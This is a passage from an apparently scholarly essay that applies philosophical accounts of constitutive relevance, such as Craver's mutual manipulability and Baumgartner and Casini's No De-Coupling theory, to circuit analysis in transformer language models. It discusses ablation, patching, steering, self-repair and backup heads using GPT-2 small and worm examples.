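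Friedman and Duede (2026) make a stronger claim in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, which is aimed mainly at research that looks inside language models for beliefs, desires and intentions. Some researchers have trained a small classifier, called a probe, to tell from a model's activations whether a sentence is true. A probe's success may not show that the model believes the sentence, because the model might only accept it, as people do when they treat something as true for a practical purpose without believing it. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay much the same from one situation to another, while acceptance changes with what is at stake. To tell them apart, one has to vary the evidence and the stakes and see what the model does. Friedman and Duede doubt that current probes are fine-grained enough to distinguish the two.

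They take their model from a 2017 critique of neuroscience by Krakauer and colleagues. One of its examples concerns weakly electric fish, which sense their surroundings by producing an electric field. When two of these fish meet, each adjusts its field to avoid interfering with the other's. Scientists mapped this response by applying electrical signals to the whole fish. They realized only after watching the fish catch prey that signals covering the whole body mostly come from other fish, while prey produce signals that affect a small area. When the scientists applied signals to small areas, they discovered a filtering mechanism that they had missed in the earlier experiments.

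For language models, Friedman and Duede suggest varying the conversation by changing the model's training or instructions, the kind of prompt, the tools the model can use, or how much of the earlier conversation it can draw on. They think this kind of study should come first, and that mechanistic methods are not even the largest part of the answer to questions such as when to trust a model.

Their examples support the first half of this better than the second. The scientists who watched the fish catch prey then went back to the nervous system with better signals and found a mechanism. In circuit research, the counterpart of the whole-body signal is a set of prompts built from a few templates. Wang and colleagues found a circuit using 15 templates, but they based those templates on their own idea of the task. Text that introduces people in separate sentences, or in which three people exchange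 things, might activate heads that no sentence from those templates would.

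## Constitutive relevance: what makes a part a component

Once a researcher has chosen a phenomenon, the next task is to find out which parts of the system belong to its mechanism. For example, a tap on the head makes the roundworm *C. elegans* move backwards, and biologists can explain this from start to finish. Touch-sensitive neurons called ALML and ALMR fire, signals pass through a network to the motor neurons, and muscles contract. The worm's gut presumably has no place in this explanation. Constitutive relevance is the relation to the behavior that the neurons have and the gut lacks.

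In *Explaining the Brain* (2007), Craver made constitutive relevance the standard for judging explanations in neuroscience. A good explanation of how something works should describe all the relevant components and nothing else, so a criterion of relevance has to exclude parts as well as include them.

### Parts that are involved but not components

A background condition makes a phenomenon possible without belonging to its mechanism. In a word-stem completion task, for example, people see the first few letters of a word and are asked to finish it. They need a beating heart to do this, but Baumgartner and Casini (2025) report in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation* that Craver did not count the heartbeat as a component of the mechanism for completing words.

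A sterile effect is an effect of a component that does not contribute to the phenomenon. For example, the heart's valves make a thumping noise as they shut, but the noise does not help pump blood.

A mere correlate changes along with the phenomenon without helping to produce it. For example, when people perform a mental task, blood flow in the brain increases, which MRI scanners can detect. Craver argued that preventing the increase would not prevent people from performing the task, so the increase is not part of the mechanism. One could also call it a sterile effect because active neurons cause it, and Craver discussed mere correlates and sterile effects together.

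### Mutual manipulability

Craver based a test for components on what neuroscientists do in the laboratory. In bottom-up experiments, they inhibit or stimulate a part and watch what the whole system does. In top-down experiments, they get the system to do something and record from its parts. For example, a biologist might disable the worm's ALML neuron and see whether the worm still backs away from a tap, then tap an intact worm and see whether the neuron fires.

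The mutual manipulability test combines the two. If S is the system and X is the candidate, three conditions are together sufficient to establish that X's activity is constitutively relevant to S's behaviour:

1. X is a part of S.
2. One can change S's behaviour by intervening to change X's activity.
3. One can change X's activity by intervening to change S's behaviour.

Craver gave a separate condition for irrelevance. To establish that a part X is irrelevant to S's behaviour, it is enough to show that changing X's activity doesn't change S's behaviour and that changing S's behaviour doesn't change X's activity. If only one of these changes has an effect, the test is inconclusive.

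| Part and phenomenon | Does changing the part change the phenomenon? | Does changing the phenomenon change the part? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALML neuron, worm's reversal | Yes | Yes | Relevant |
| Heartbeat, completing a word | Yes | Hardly | None |
| Extra blood flow, mental task | No | Yes | None |
| Ashtray, car's movement | No | No | Irrelevant |

The test therefore leaves undecided whether the heartbeat and the blood flow, which Craver wanted to exclude, are components. Baumgartner and Casini point out that Craver repeatedly excluded parts because they failed the test, as in the argument about blood flow. In an earlier paper, *An Abductive Theory of Constitution* (2017), they had read Craver as saying that a part is irrelevant if it fails either half of the test. Craver, Glennan and Povich reply in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited* (2021) that this reading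 misplaces a negation, since Craver's condition for irrelevance requires a part to fail both halves. They are right about the wording, but the test as worded is too weak to support Craver's argument about blood flow.

### The objection from non-surgical interventions

A more fundamental objection concerns what counts as an intervention. Craver used James Woodward's definition, under which an ideal intervention on A with respect to B changes A and affects B only through A. For example, someone testing whether barometers affect the weather could push a barometer's needle by hand, which is an ideal intervention. Lowering the air pressure is not, because it would also change the weather by a route other than the barometer. Philosophers call ideal interventions surgical and call those that affect B by two or more routes fat-handed.

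Baumgartner and Gebharter (2016), in *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness*, argue that nobody can intervene surgically on a phenomenon with respect to its own constituents. Their argument relies on four premises:

1. A phenomenon cannot change unless at least one of its constituents changes. (Philosophers say that the phenomenon supervenes on its constituents.)
2. A phenomenon and its constituents do not cause changes in one another.
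3. An ideal intervention on a phenomenon with respect to a constituent affects the constituent only by way of the phenomenon.
4. Mutual manipulability requires an ideal intervention on the phenomenon that changes the constituent.

Their example is the mimosa, a plant that folds its leaves when touched. Certain cells release potassium ions, the pressure inside them drops, and their tissue collapses. Suppose a botanist touches a leaf and it folds. By the first premise, at least one constituent must also have changed, say the potassium. By the second, the folding did not cause the potassium release. The touch must therefore have affected the potassium by a route that does not go through the folding, so by the third premise the touch is not an ideal intervention.

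The same reasoning applies to anything else that makes the leaf fold. A botanist might find a cause that changes the pressure without affecting the potassium. This could count as an ideal intervention on the folding with respect to the potassium, but it can't satisfy the fourth premise because the potassium doesn't change. No part can ever pass the test, so if passing is necessary for relevance, no phenomenon has any constituents, and if passing is only sufficient, the test is useless.

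One could avoid the conflict by giving up the second premise. Bert Leuridan has argued that constitution is a form of causation that runs in both directions. Most mechanists side with Craver and Bechtel, who argued in 2007 that wholes and their parts cannot cause each other, because causes must be distinct from their effects and wholes overlap with their parts. For instance, a neuron's electrical pulse does not cause its own rising phase, because the rising phase is part of the pulse. Romero (2015), in *Why There Isn't Inter-Level Causation in Mechanisms*, describes the conflict as an inconsistent triad of Woodward's theory of causation, mutual manipulability and the denial of causation between levels, but thinks a suitable interpretation can reconcile them.

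### Matched interlevel experiments

Craver and colleagues reject the fourth premise. In their view, a top-down experiment intervenes on a phenomenon's input, not on the phenomenon as a whole. When someone taps a worm's head and the worm moves backward, the tap is the input, the movement is the output, and the phenomenon is the whole process from one to the other. Because the tap, the firing of the ALML neuron and the backward movement are separate events, one can cause another in the ordinary way, and the tap can be an ideal intervention.

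This approach builds on Harinen (2014), who introduced the term "causal inbetweenness" in *Mutual Manipulability and Causal Inbetweenness*. Craver and colleagues hold that constitutive relevance is causal betweenness. The ALML neuron's firing is relevant to the worm's reversal because the tap contributes to the firing and the firing contributes to the backward movement. They distinguish this claim about what relevance is from the question of how scientists can detect it. For detection, they propose matched interlevel experiments, with four conditions that are jointly sufficient to establish that a part and its activity are relevant:

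1. When an experimenter supplies the input but prevents or inhibits the part's activity, the output changes or fails to occur.
2. When an experimenter stimulates the part's activity, the output occurs.
3. When an experimenter supplies the input and the output occurs, the part's activity occurs too.
4. The activities in the inhibiting and stimulating experiments are of the same kind as the activity in the observing experiment, and their quantities fall within overlapping ranges.

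The matching condition prevents researchers from combining results about different activities. Suppose a tap makes a worm's neuron fire in rhythmic bursts, and an experimenter then makes the worm turn by driving that neuron at a steady 80 pulses a second. "Activation" describes both, but the steady firing may be nothing like the neuron's response to a tap.

Quantities can mislead in a similar way. Brushing a worm's head makes the ALML neuron fire faster, and extreme stimulation can make it fire so fast that it dies. Brushing never kills the neuron, but without the matching condition, one might conclude that the faster firing lies causally between the brushing and the neuron's death. Craver and colleagues admit that they cannot yet say in general when two activities are of the same kind, or what counts as overlap.

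They also describe two kinds of component that their experiments can miss. A person's two kidneys both regulate the concentration of the blood plasma, but either can do it alone. If a surgeon removes one, the other compensates and the output stays the same, unless the system is under heavy strain. The removed kidney therefore fails the inhibition condition, even though it was helping to regulate the plasma.

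Their other example is the bottom bracket of a bicycle, which holds the spindle that connects the two pedal cranks. Without it, pedalling would not move the bicycle. But stimulating the bracket cannot drive the bicycle, as turning the spindle could, and pedalling does not change the bracket. Craver and colleagues nevertheless count it as a component and say every mechanism they know of relies on similarly stable structures. For these reasons, they present the four conditions as sufficient but not necessary. Researchers can also use other evidence, such as the order of events or which parts connect to which.

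Aizawa (2025) objects in *Manipulationist New Mechanism* that the account applies only to experiments that cross levels. Scientists also interpret single-level experiments and combine them with cross-level ones, which Aizawa thinks the account cannot accommodate.

### Whether the new test can exclude anything

In their 2025 paper, Baumgartner and Casini argue that matched interlevel experiments can never show a part to be irrelevant. Extra blood flow fails the inhibition condition, but so does a kidney, which is a component, so failing the condition does not establish irrelevance. Scientists therefore cannot use these experiments to criticize an explanation for including irrelevant parts, whereas mutual manipulability did have a condition for irrelevance.

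They illustrate this with a debate about whether things outside the body can be part of a person's thinking. The new test is not a neutral way to settle that debate, because it can count an external device as a component but can never rule one out. Several philosophers have nevertheless proposed it as neutral, and one has used it to argue that a wearable holographic device is part of how its user predicts the structure of proteins.

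This objection is stronger against the experiments than against causal betweenness. If relevance is causal betweenness, a part that does not lie between the input and the output is irrelevant, whether or not the four conditions can show it. The extra blood flow would be irrelevant because it does not help produce the output. But this reply works only if the meaning of "between" is clear, and Baumgartner and Casini argue that it is not.

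On one reading, a part lies between the input and the output if it is on a causal path from one to the other. The four conditions are then stricter than necessary. Observation shows that the input affects the part, and either inhibition or stimulation shows that the part affects the output. Two experiments would therefore establish the path, and the matching condition would be unnecessary.

Craver and colleagues seem to want something stronger, a continuous process that runs from the input through the part to the output. For this, the four conditions are not enough. Baumgartner and Casini prove the point with a set of logical equations, which one can translate into an imaginary worm with neurons A and B. Tapping the worm always activates B, but A behaves differently at different temperatures:

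| Temperature | What activates neuron A | What makes the worm reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Cold | A is always active | A and B active together |
| Mild | Only an experimenter's stimulation | A alone |
| Warm | A tap | B alone |

If an experimenter inhibits A and taps the worm in the cold, the worm doesn't reverse. Stimulating A at a mild temperature makes the worm reverse. When the experimenter taps the worm in the warm, A becomes active and the worm reverses. If A's activity is the same each time, all four conditions hold. But a tap doesn't make the worm reverse through A at any temperature, because A responds to taps only in the warm, where A's activity has no effect on the reversal.

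A fairly simple repair would be to require that all the experiments take place under the same conditions. Mutual manipulability already limited its experiments to "the conditions relevant to the request for explanation", but the four new conditions omit this phrase. Restoring it and using the same experimental conditions throughout would exclude neuron A.

The bracket is harder to accommodate because pedalling does not affect it, so it isn't causally between the pedalling and the movement on either reading. Craver and colleagues reply that the bracket is part of an event that lies between them, the turning of the spindle in the bracket. According to Baumgartner and Casini, the same is true of the friction of the tyres and the weight of the frame. If everything that has to stay in place for the process to work is a component, gravity and mild temperatures are components of cycling. One could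 count only standing conditions that are parts of the bicycle, but Craver and colleagues no longer define a phenomenon as the behaviour of a whole object or require a component to be part of one. They also need to explain why the bracket is a component of cycling if the heartbeat is only a background condition for completing words.

### Whether constitution becomes causation

Baumgartner and Casini also object that the new account turns constitution into a form of causation. Tapping the worm changes the input, which may change the output, but it doesn't change the relation between them, which is the phenomenon. Changing that relation would take something like rewiring the worm's brain. On this account, then, nobody manipulates the phenomenon, so the account loses the mutual dependence between whole and part that Craver originally described. It keeps only a chain of causes, which scientists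 already have well-developed methods for finding.

Şerban (2026) similarly argues in *Rethinking interlevel experiments* that the new account solves the problem of incoherent interventions, but does so by reducing constitutive relevance to causal mediation, in which one thing affects another through something in between. Classic experiments on the action potential can meet all the formal requirements without anyone having to interpret them as about constitution.

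Craver and colleagues would accept much of this, because they describe constitutive relevance as a kind of causal mediation. They would add that the neuron's firing is still part of the worm's reversal, not a cause of it. That is true but adds little to the explanation. If A causes B and B causes C, we can name the whole sequence and call B part of it without learning anything new about how A leads to C.

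Şerban doubts that this is a serious loss for the study of mechanisms. On Şerban's view, mechanistic explanations are powerful because scientists are good at investigating complicated causal structures at several scales, and this work does not require constitution to be a separate relation. Someone who only wants to know how a tap makes the worm reverse can therefore accept causal betweenness. The objection matters more to philosophers who hoped that mechanisms involved a distinct kind of explanation.

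### The No De-Coupling theory

Baumgartner and Casini want to preserve that distinct kind of explanation. Their alternative, the No De-Coupling theory, starts from the fact that defeated mutual manipulability. If nobody can change a phenomenon without also directly changing one of its constituents, then perhaps this impossibility is what makes them constituents. On their theory, a part is constitutively relevant to a phenomenon if and only if it belongs to some set that meets four conditions:

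1. The members of the set are parts of the phenomenon in space and time.
2. Every cause of the phenomenon in the analysis is also a cause of at least one member of the set.
3. No member is redundant, so removing any of them would break the second condition.
4. The second condition continues to hold however many further causes of the phenomenon one adds to the analysis.

The fourth condition distinguishes constitution from coincidence. Suppose everything a botanist has tried so far changes either both the folding of a mimosa leaf and the pressure in its cells, or neither. This pattern would also appear if the folding and the pressure were separate things that happened to share those causes, but then the botanist should eventually find something that changes the folding but not the pressure. If a long and varied search finds nothing, the best explanation is that the pressure change is part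 of the folding. Baumgartner and Casini call their theory abductive because it relies on this kind of inference to the best explanation.

They illustrate the theory with a cruising car. The engine, the transmission and the wheels are components of the mechanism for cruising, while the air conditioning, which the engine runs, is a sterile effect. Turning off the engine stops both the car and the air conditioning, but the air conditioning is redundant in any set that already contains the engine. The ashtray is similarly redundant, because an accident that dents it and stops the car also damages the engine.

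A simplified version, with two of the components and two causes, shows how the test for redundancy works:

| What the driver does | Engine changes? | Wheels change? | Air conditioning changes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns off the engine | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Brakes while out of gear | No | Yes | No |

The engine alone is not a suitable set, because braking out of gear slows the car without changing the engine. Adding the wheels fixes this, and the air conditioning is then unnecessary. But the wheels change in both rows of the table, so they are enough by themselves, and the engine is as redundant as the air conditioning. As stated, the theory therefore seems to exclude the engine from the mechanism that makes a car move. The same problem can arise whenever the components form a chain, because causes that act early in the chain usually change the last link too.

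One could count only direct effects. Turning off the engine affects the wheels only through the engine, so the engine would no longer be redundant, while the air conditioning still would be. Baumgartner and Gebharter's earlier discussion suggests something like this, since it describes causes that act directly on both the phenomenon and one constituent. However, whether an effect is direct depends on which parts the analysis includes. If it includes the fuel injectors, turning off the ignition may affect the engine only indirectly.

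Under the theory, both kidneys in Craver and colleagues' kidney exception are components, although perhaps not in the same set. The bracket in their other exception is not a component, assuming it and the bicycle's movement have no causes in common. This assumption is questionable because dust and rust can increase the friction in the bracket, as Baumgartner and Casini themselves mention, and friction slows the bicycle.

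The theory is also laborious to apply. Baumgartner and Casini stress that no single experiment could settle whether a part is a constituent, even in ideal conditions, and they give no general rule for how long to search. Finding a surgical cause shows that a particular set was wrong, but any member of that set might still belong to another. Evidence that a part is irrelevant therefore has to come from a long, unsuccessful search for a suitable set. The theory defines both relevance and irrelevance, which matched interlevel experiments don't do, but this advantage is smaller in practice.

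In 2017, Baumgartner and Casini had not yet compared their theory with real research. Serban and Holm (2020) did so in *Constitutive relevance in interlevel experiments*, using studies of memory and of the lasting changes in connections between neurons that may underlie it. They concluded that the theory describes such experiments better than mutual manipulability does.

A less ambitious option is to keep causal betweenness and add a test for irrelevance. Baumgartner and Casini describe a standard one, in which the experimenter varies the input while holding every other route to the output fixed. In the imaginary worm, fixing neuron B's activity would show that taps never produce a reversal through neuron A, whatever the temperature. The test would also work for the kidneys, since holding one kidney's activity constant would show what the other contributes. It cannot detect the bracket, because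 pedalling doesn't change it. The test requires experimenters to know and control every other route, which is very difficult in a brain and much easier in a trained network.

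## Testing circuit membership by interlevel experiments

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, point out that researchers know a network's causal structure down to single parameters, can read every activation at once, and can intervene as often as they like, although the parameters have no obvious meaning. Interlevel experiments should therefore be much easier to run on a transformer than on a worm, which makes transformers well suited to testing how much these experiments can establish.

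### The four conditions in a transformer

Each condition of matched interlevel experiments has a counterpart in circuit research. The table's example is a name mover head, which copies "Mary" to the end of "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to".

| Condition | In the worm | In GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|
| Inhibition | Disable the neuron, tap the head, watch for the reversal | Ablate the head while the model reads the sentence, and measure its preference for "Mary" |
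| Stimulation | Drive the neuron and watch for the reversal | Patch the head's output into a run on a sentence about other people, and see whether "Mary" becomes more likely |
| Observation | Tap the head and record from the neuron | Run the sentence and record where the head attends and what it writes |
| Matching | Drive the neuron only as a tap would | Use only activations that the head has on ordinary text |

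Patching can serve as inhibition or stimulation, depending on which run supplies the activation. Bayat Makou and colleagues explain that copying an activation from an altered sentence into the original run tests whether the component is necessary, while copying from the original into the altered run tests whether it is sufficient. This sufficiency is conditional on everything else the model computes on the altered sentence. Researchers also stimulate networks by steering, which adds a multiple of some direction to the residual stream.

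Almost any model component meets the observation condition unless the researcher specifies which activity to look for. A neuron in a worm may stay silent during a reversal, but an attention head writes some vector on every input. The researcher therefore has to look for a specific activity, such as attending to "Mary" and copying the name, rather than count any output as activity.

Inhibition can mislead even when a researcher has found the right heads. When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. Ordinary ablation would therefore have made the name movers look almost irrelevant. Patching only the direct path from a name mover to the output, which prevents later heads from responding, had a large effect. Circuit researchers need to separate a head's direct contribution from this compensation.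 A surgeon can't do the same with an organ, because the rest of the body responds to its removal.

### Zero ablation and strong steering

Disabling a neuron leaves it silent, which is a normal state for a neuron, but attention heads generally have no such resting state. If a head's output on ordinary text always has a strength between 3 and 5, setting it to zero (zero ablation) creates a state that ordinary text never produces, which violates the matching condition. Wang and colleagues add that later components may rely on the usual value, and they found zero ablation noisy in practice. Mueller notes in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) that zero is a better choice for units whose default value is zero, such as the latents of a sparse autoencoder.

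One of the side effects comes from layer normalization. Before the model computes its logits, it divides the residual stream by a scale that grows with the size of the stream. Removing a head's output usually shrinks the stream, so the model divides by less and amplifies everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured this for a head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model, on the 2% of tokens where the head contributed most to the correct answer. Zero ablation reduced the scale on all of these tokens. Replacing the head's output with an average reduced it on 98.75% of them, and replacing it with an output from other text reduced it on 90.66%. For another head in the same layer, zero ablation could raise the correct answer's logit even though the head had been raising it too. Taken at face value, that result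 would suggest that the head worked against the correct answer.

Averages can also break the matching condition. Suppose a head writes (4, 0) for one name and (0, 4) for another. The head may never produce the average, (2, 2). Substituting an output that the head produced on other text avoids this problem, but that output may not fit the other activations in the run. Rushing and Nanda warn that ablation can create combinations of activations that no input could produce. Craver and colleagues compare the ranges of a single part's activity, so their condition would need to cover combinations too.

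Steering breaks the condition when it is too strong. Suppose a feature's strength varies between 0 and 10 on ordinary text, and the model starts to repeat itself only when a researcher raises the strength above 30. The repetition is then like the death of an overstimulated neuron, which brushing the worm would never cause. It shows what the model does when someone overdrives the feature, but not what the feature contributes to the model's normal behavior. A researcher can check by steering within the normal range and seeing whether a smaller version of the effect remains. Rushing and Nanda, for example, found a head in GPT-2 medium whose contribution to the correct word fell when they added three times its own output to the stream it reads. That is a large disturbance, but the fall was proportional to the amount added, which suggests that the effect doesn't depend on an extreme intervention.

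### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Craver's conditions test one part at a time. Wang and colleagues instead test a whole list of parts, by three criteria. Let F be the average logit difference, M the full model and C the circuit, which they run by replacing everything outside it with averages. C is faithful if F(C) is close to F(M). It is complete if the two also stay close when a researcher removes the same heads from both. For any set K of heads in the circuit, they define:

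incompleteness = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

This should be small for every K. The circuit is minimal if every head v in it makes a difference after the removal of some set K of the others:

minimality of v = |F(C without K and v) − F(C without K)|

Here the score needs to be large for only one choice of K.

Wang and colleagues explain the need for the extra criteria with a model that contains two identical circuits, either of which is enough on its own. Suppose the model's logit difference is 4 and C is just one of the circuits. C also gives 4, so it is perfectly faithful. But if K is all of C, removing K leaves nothing of C, while the model still scores 4 using the other circuit, so the incompleteness is 4. A list that includes both circuits avoids this, and it is still minimal, because each part matters once the other circuit is removed.

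For the indirect object identification circuit, removing random sets of heads or whole classes of heads gave low incompleteness scores. An exhaustive search for the worst sets was infeasible because 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. A search that added one head at a time found sets with scores of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. These sets mixed heads from several classes, with no known common feature. Every head passed the minimality test, though some changed the result by as little as 1% of the original logit difference.

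A smaller circuit, without the backup and negative name movers and some of the other heads, came within 0.1 of the full model, whereas the 26-head circuit differed from it by 0.46. Faithfulness alone would therefore have favoured the smaller circuit. But removing random sets or whole classes of heads showed that the smaller circuit was less complete.

Together, completeness and minimality come close to Craver's demand that an explanation include all the relevant components and nothing else. They also fill two gaps in matched interlevel experiments. A redundant part can pass minimality even if inhibiting it alone has no effect, and a part that fails for every K can be left off the list. However, a list could satisfy all three criteria without showing which head copies and which detects repetition, so researchers still need observation and stimulation to identify the heads' activities.

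Bayat Makou and colleagues, citing Shi and colleagues (2024), report that many published circuits fail strict tests of both sufficiency and necessity.

### Almost everything lies between input and output

If constitutive relevance is causal betweenness, a part belongs to the mechanism when the input contributes to its activity and its activity contributes to the output. This criterion excludes very little in a transformer. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin et al., 2026) describes the standard graph of GPT-2 small, in which every head receives edges from all components in earlier layers and the output receives edges from every component. All 144 heads and 12 MLPs therefore lie on some path from the input sentence to the prediction. The exceptions are small, such as last-layer heads acting at earlier words, whose results no later layer can carry to the final position.

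Requiring an active process, instead of a path along which influence is merely possible, excludes few heads. The weights are rarely exactly zero, so changing the names in a sentence usually changes a head's output a little, which usually shifts the logits a little. A worm's gut is easier to exclude because its connections to the motor neurons are much sparser.

Researchers usually respond by requiring a minimum effect on the output. Mueller shows that this can miss a component that helps produce an important intermediate result but has no measurable effect on the final output. The argument starts from an example by the philosopher Ned Hall, in which a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The ducking depends on the boulder and the survival depends on the ducking, but the survival doesn't depend on the boulder, because the hiker would also have lived without it. Dependence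 therefore need not carry through a causal chain, and Mueller expects that in networks it often won't, because they have so many parallel paths.

Mueller discusses an example from the language model Pythia 70M. An earlier study had traced how the model continues numbered lists, and its circuit contained a feature for "the next item in a sequence" with nothing leading into it. Mueller repeated the search, measuring effects on that feature's activation instead of on the model's prediction. This revealed features for particular numbers, which fed into features for lists of numbers and then for increasing sequences. It also revealed a feature for numbered citations, which may reflect the chosen texts more than how the model counts. Keeping every local dependency would fill the circuit with features like this last one, but requiring an effect on the output leaves the sequence feature unexplained.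 Mueller suggests that this requirement is reasonable for someone who wants to edit or prune a model, but that someone who wants to know how it will generalize should keep at least some local dependencies.

A threshold on effect size is easiest to defend when the effects have a clear gap. If ablating five heads lowers the logit difference by 1.2, 0.9, 0.8, 0.02 and 0.01, any threshold from 0.05 to 0.7 picks out the same three heads, so the division is already present in the effects. If the effects are 1.2, 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.35, the circuit depends on where the threshold is set. Rushing and Nanda think real cases are more like the first list, because a few components matter far more than the rest, but they expect mistakes about borderline components. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend repeating an automatic search and keeping the connections that most runs select. This deals with noise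 in the search, but the researcher still has to choose the threshold.

Thresholds also exclude parts that matter only together. Suppose 100 components each contribute 0.02. None would pass a threshold of 0.1, yet together they contribute 2. GPT-2 small's later MLPs may be a real example, since ablating any one of them had little effect on the name task, but ablating all of them left the model unable to perform it. Causal betweenness does not set a minimum contribution, so a threshold is an addition to the theory. It is principled if the researcher makes it part of the question, for example by asking which heads account for at least a tenth of the preference for "Mary". Membership then becomes a matter of degree with a stated cut-off, which is weaker than the division Craver wanted between components and everything else.

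### Components and background conditions

Craver excluded the heartbeat from the mechanism for completing words, even though nobody could complete a word without it. Layer normalization and the earliest layers might also be background conditions rather than parts of a circuit, since nearly everything a transformer does depends on them. Wang and colleagues did not intervene on layer normalization or the MLPs, including the first MLP, in their main experiments, so those experiments are not evidence that either is only a background condition.

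Take the final normalization first. If S is the scale before an ablation and S′ the scale after it, Rushing and Nanda show that, for a last-layer head with no components after it:

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × change in the head's own contribution

Suppose the correct word has a logit of 15, the head contributed 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. Removing the head subtracts 1.02 × 0.5, or 0.51, from the logit, but the change in scale adds 0.02 × 15, or 0.30. The logit falls by only 0.21, so a 2% change in scale has hidden more than half of the head's contribution.

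The scale thus affects how strongly the model prefers "Mary". It varies with the sentence, and one can raise or lower it by intervening. There is therefore a good case for counting it as a component if the phenomenon is the size of the preference, but no case if the phenomenon is which name scores higher, because dividing both names' scores by the same positive number can't change their order.

Early layers are harder to classify. McGrath and colleagues found that ablating an early layer had a large total effect on the answer, although early layers contributed almost nothing to it directly. Stopping a person's heart would likewise affect their ability to complete a word only indirectly. But the heart beats the same way whichever word the person is completing, while the first MLP's output at a name presumably depends on the name. Patching in the output from a sentence about Sarah would test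 this. If the patch made the model more likely to answer "Sarah", the MLP would be carrying the information the task is about, so it would not be a background condition, even if many other tasks also need it.

This suggests a criterion: a part is background if its activity stays the same across the inputs the researcher is contrasting. Replacing activations with averages already applies a similar criterion, since averages keep what is constant. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three unrelated names. If they had used sentences from the task itself, where one name always occurs twice, the ablation would have preserved the information that a name was repeated. They also averaged within each template, which kept grammar in the background. The line between component and background therefore depends on the contrast, as the phenomenon does.

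The criterion treats the constants b₁ and b₂ that an MLP adds to its results as background. Removing them may ruin the output, but they are the same for every input text, so no observation experiment can detect them. Baumgartner and Casini reject a bicycle's bottom bracket as a component for a similar reason. If everything a process needs counted as a component, every weight in a network would count. The constants can still be part of the explanation as set-up conditions.

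### Backup heads, the hydra effect and self-repair

After ablating the name movers, Wang and colleagues looked for the heads that had taken over and kept the eight with the most direct influence. These backup heads had not all behaved the same way before the ablation. Four behaved much like name movers, two attended equally to both names and copied both, one favoured the first "John", and one seemed to follow the subjects of clauses. Wang and colleagues suspected that the backup heads came from dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training and so encourages it to work without them.

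McGrath and colleagues found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout, so dropout isn't necessary for compensation. They used 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played, and replaced the output of one layer at a time with its output on other prompts. In one case, ablating the attention heads in layer 18 led those in layer 20 to contribute more. They call this the hydra effect. When they ablated middle layers, changes in later layers restored about 70% of what the correct answer's logit would otherwise have lost.

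Not all of that 70% comes from other components taking over the ablated component's function. Late MLPs often lower the logit of the most likely word, and they lower it less after an ablation. Suppose a head adds 1 to that logit and a later MLP subtracts 0.7 in response. Ablating the head removes both contributions, so the logit falls by only 0.3, but nothing has replaced the head. In the model that McGrath and colleagues studied, almost all the compensation for ablating layer 23 of 32 was of this kind. A mechanist should describe the MLP as a component that opposes the head in the intact model, not as a backup.

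Rushing and Nanda call all such compensation self-repair and define it for a single head as:

self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct contribution

If a head's contribution falls by 0.5 but the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Researchers measured self-repair for individual heads in several models, using up to a million tokens of ordinary text. Many heads in later layers showed it, but the amount varied widely from token to token, and sometimes the model did better without the head. Perhaps 30% of the repair came from the normalization scale, which is a by-product of arithmetic rather than a backup.

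Some of the remaining self-repair came from small groups of neurons that, like the late MLPs, had been counteracting the ablated head. In Llama-7B, a single neuron often made up for a tenth of one head's contribution. The neurons responsible varied with the text. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten largest repairers on more than 16% of the tokens examined. Self-repair did not seem to compensate for ablating previous token and induction heads, though Rushing and Nanda present this only as an informal observation.

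Inhibition can also exaggerate a part's importance. Hu and colleagues cite experiments on zebra finches in which briefly silencing a song region disrupted singing immediately, while destroying the region disrupted it only temporarily. The sudden silencing had disturbed downstream regions. An ablation's effect always combines the loss of what the part was doing with the reaction of the rest of the system, which can make the part seem more or less important than it is.

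### A head that is silent until another fails

Two hypothetical heads illustrate the difficulty. Head A contributes 3 to the logit difference. Head B, in a later layer, writes nothing while A is working.

| Heads ablated | Logit difference |
|---|---|
| None | 3 |
| A | 2.5 |
| B | 3 |
| A and B | 0 |

Stimulating B raises the logit difference. Ablating A lowers it by only 0.5, which satisfies the inhibition condition, but a threshold of 1 would exclude A even though it produces the entire logit difference in the intact model. Without self-repair, ablating A would lower the logit difference by 3, so self-repair is −0.5 − (−3) = 2.5, all of it due to B.

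Mutual manipulability doesn't settle whether B is part of the circuit. Changing B can change the output, but performing the task doesn't change B, and Craver's test is inconclusive when only one of the two holds. Matched interlevel experiments don't settle it either. B meets the stimulation condition but not the inhibition or observation conditions, and because B is inactive during the task, the stimulated activity has nothing to match. Since the conditions are sufficient but not necessary, failing them doesn't show that B is outside the circuit.

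Mueller argues that counterfactual methods systematically miss causes when several are active and each is enough for the effect, as with the kidneys. B, by contrast, causes nothing until A fails. It is more like the hiker's ducking, because ablating A triggers B, which then preserves an answer that was not in danger before the ablation. Chen and colleagues likewise distinguish backups from separate circuits that can each support a task in the intact model.

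Baumgartner and Casini describe a test for irrelevance in which the experimenter varies the input and holds other routes fixed. Here the result depends on the output at which A is fixed. Suppose a researcher switches from a sentence without names to the one about Mary and John. If A is fixed at its output for the sentence without names, B copies "Mary" and the logit difference rises from 0 to 2.5. If A is fixed at its output for the sentence about Mary and John, B stays inactive and nothing changes. The sentence can therefore affect the model's output through B, but it never does so in the undamaged model.

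Wang and colleagues' criteria do count B as part of the circuit. A circuit containing only A is perfectly faithful, but it is incomplete because, when A is removed, the circuit outputs 0 and the model outputs 2.5. B also passes the minimality test if K contains A.

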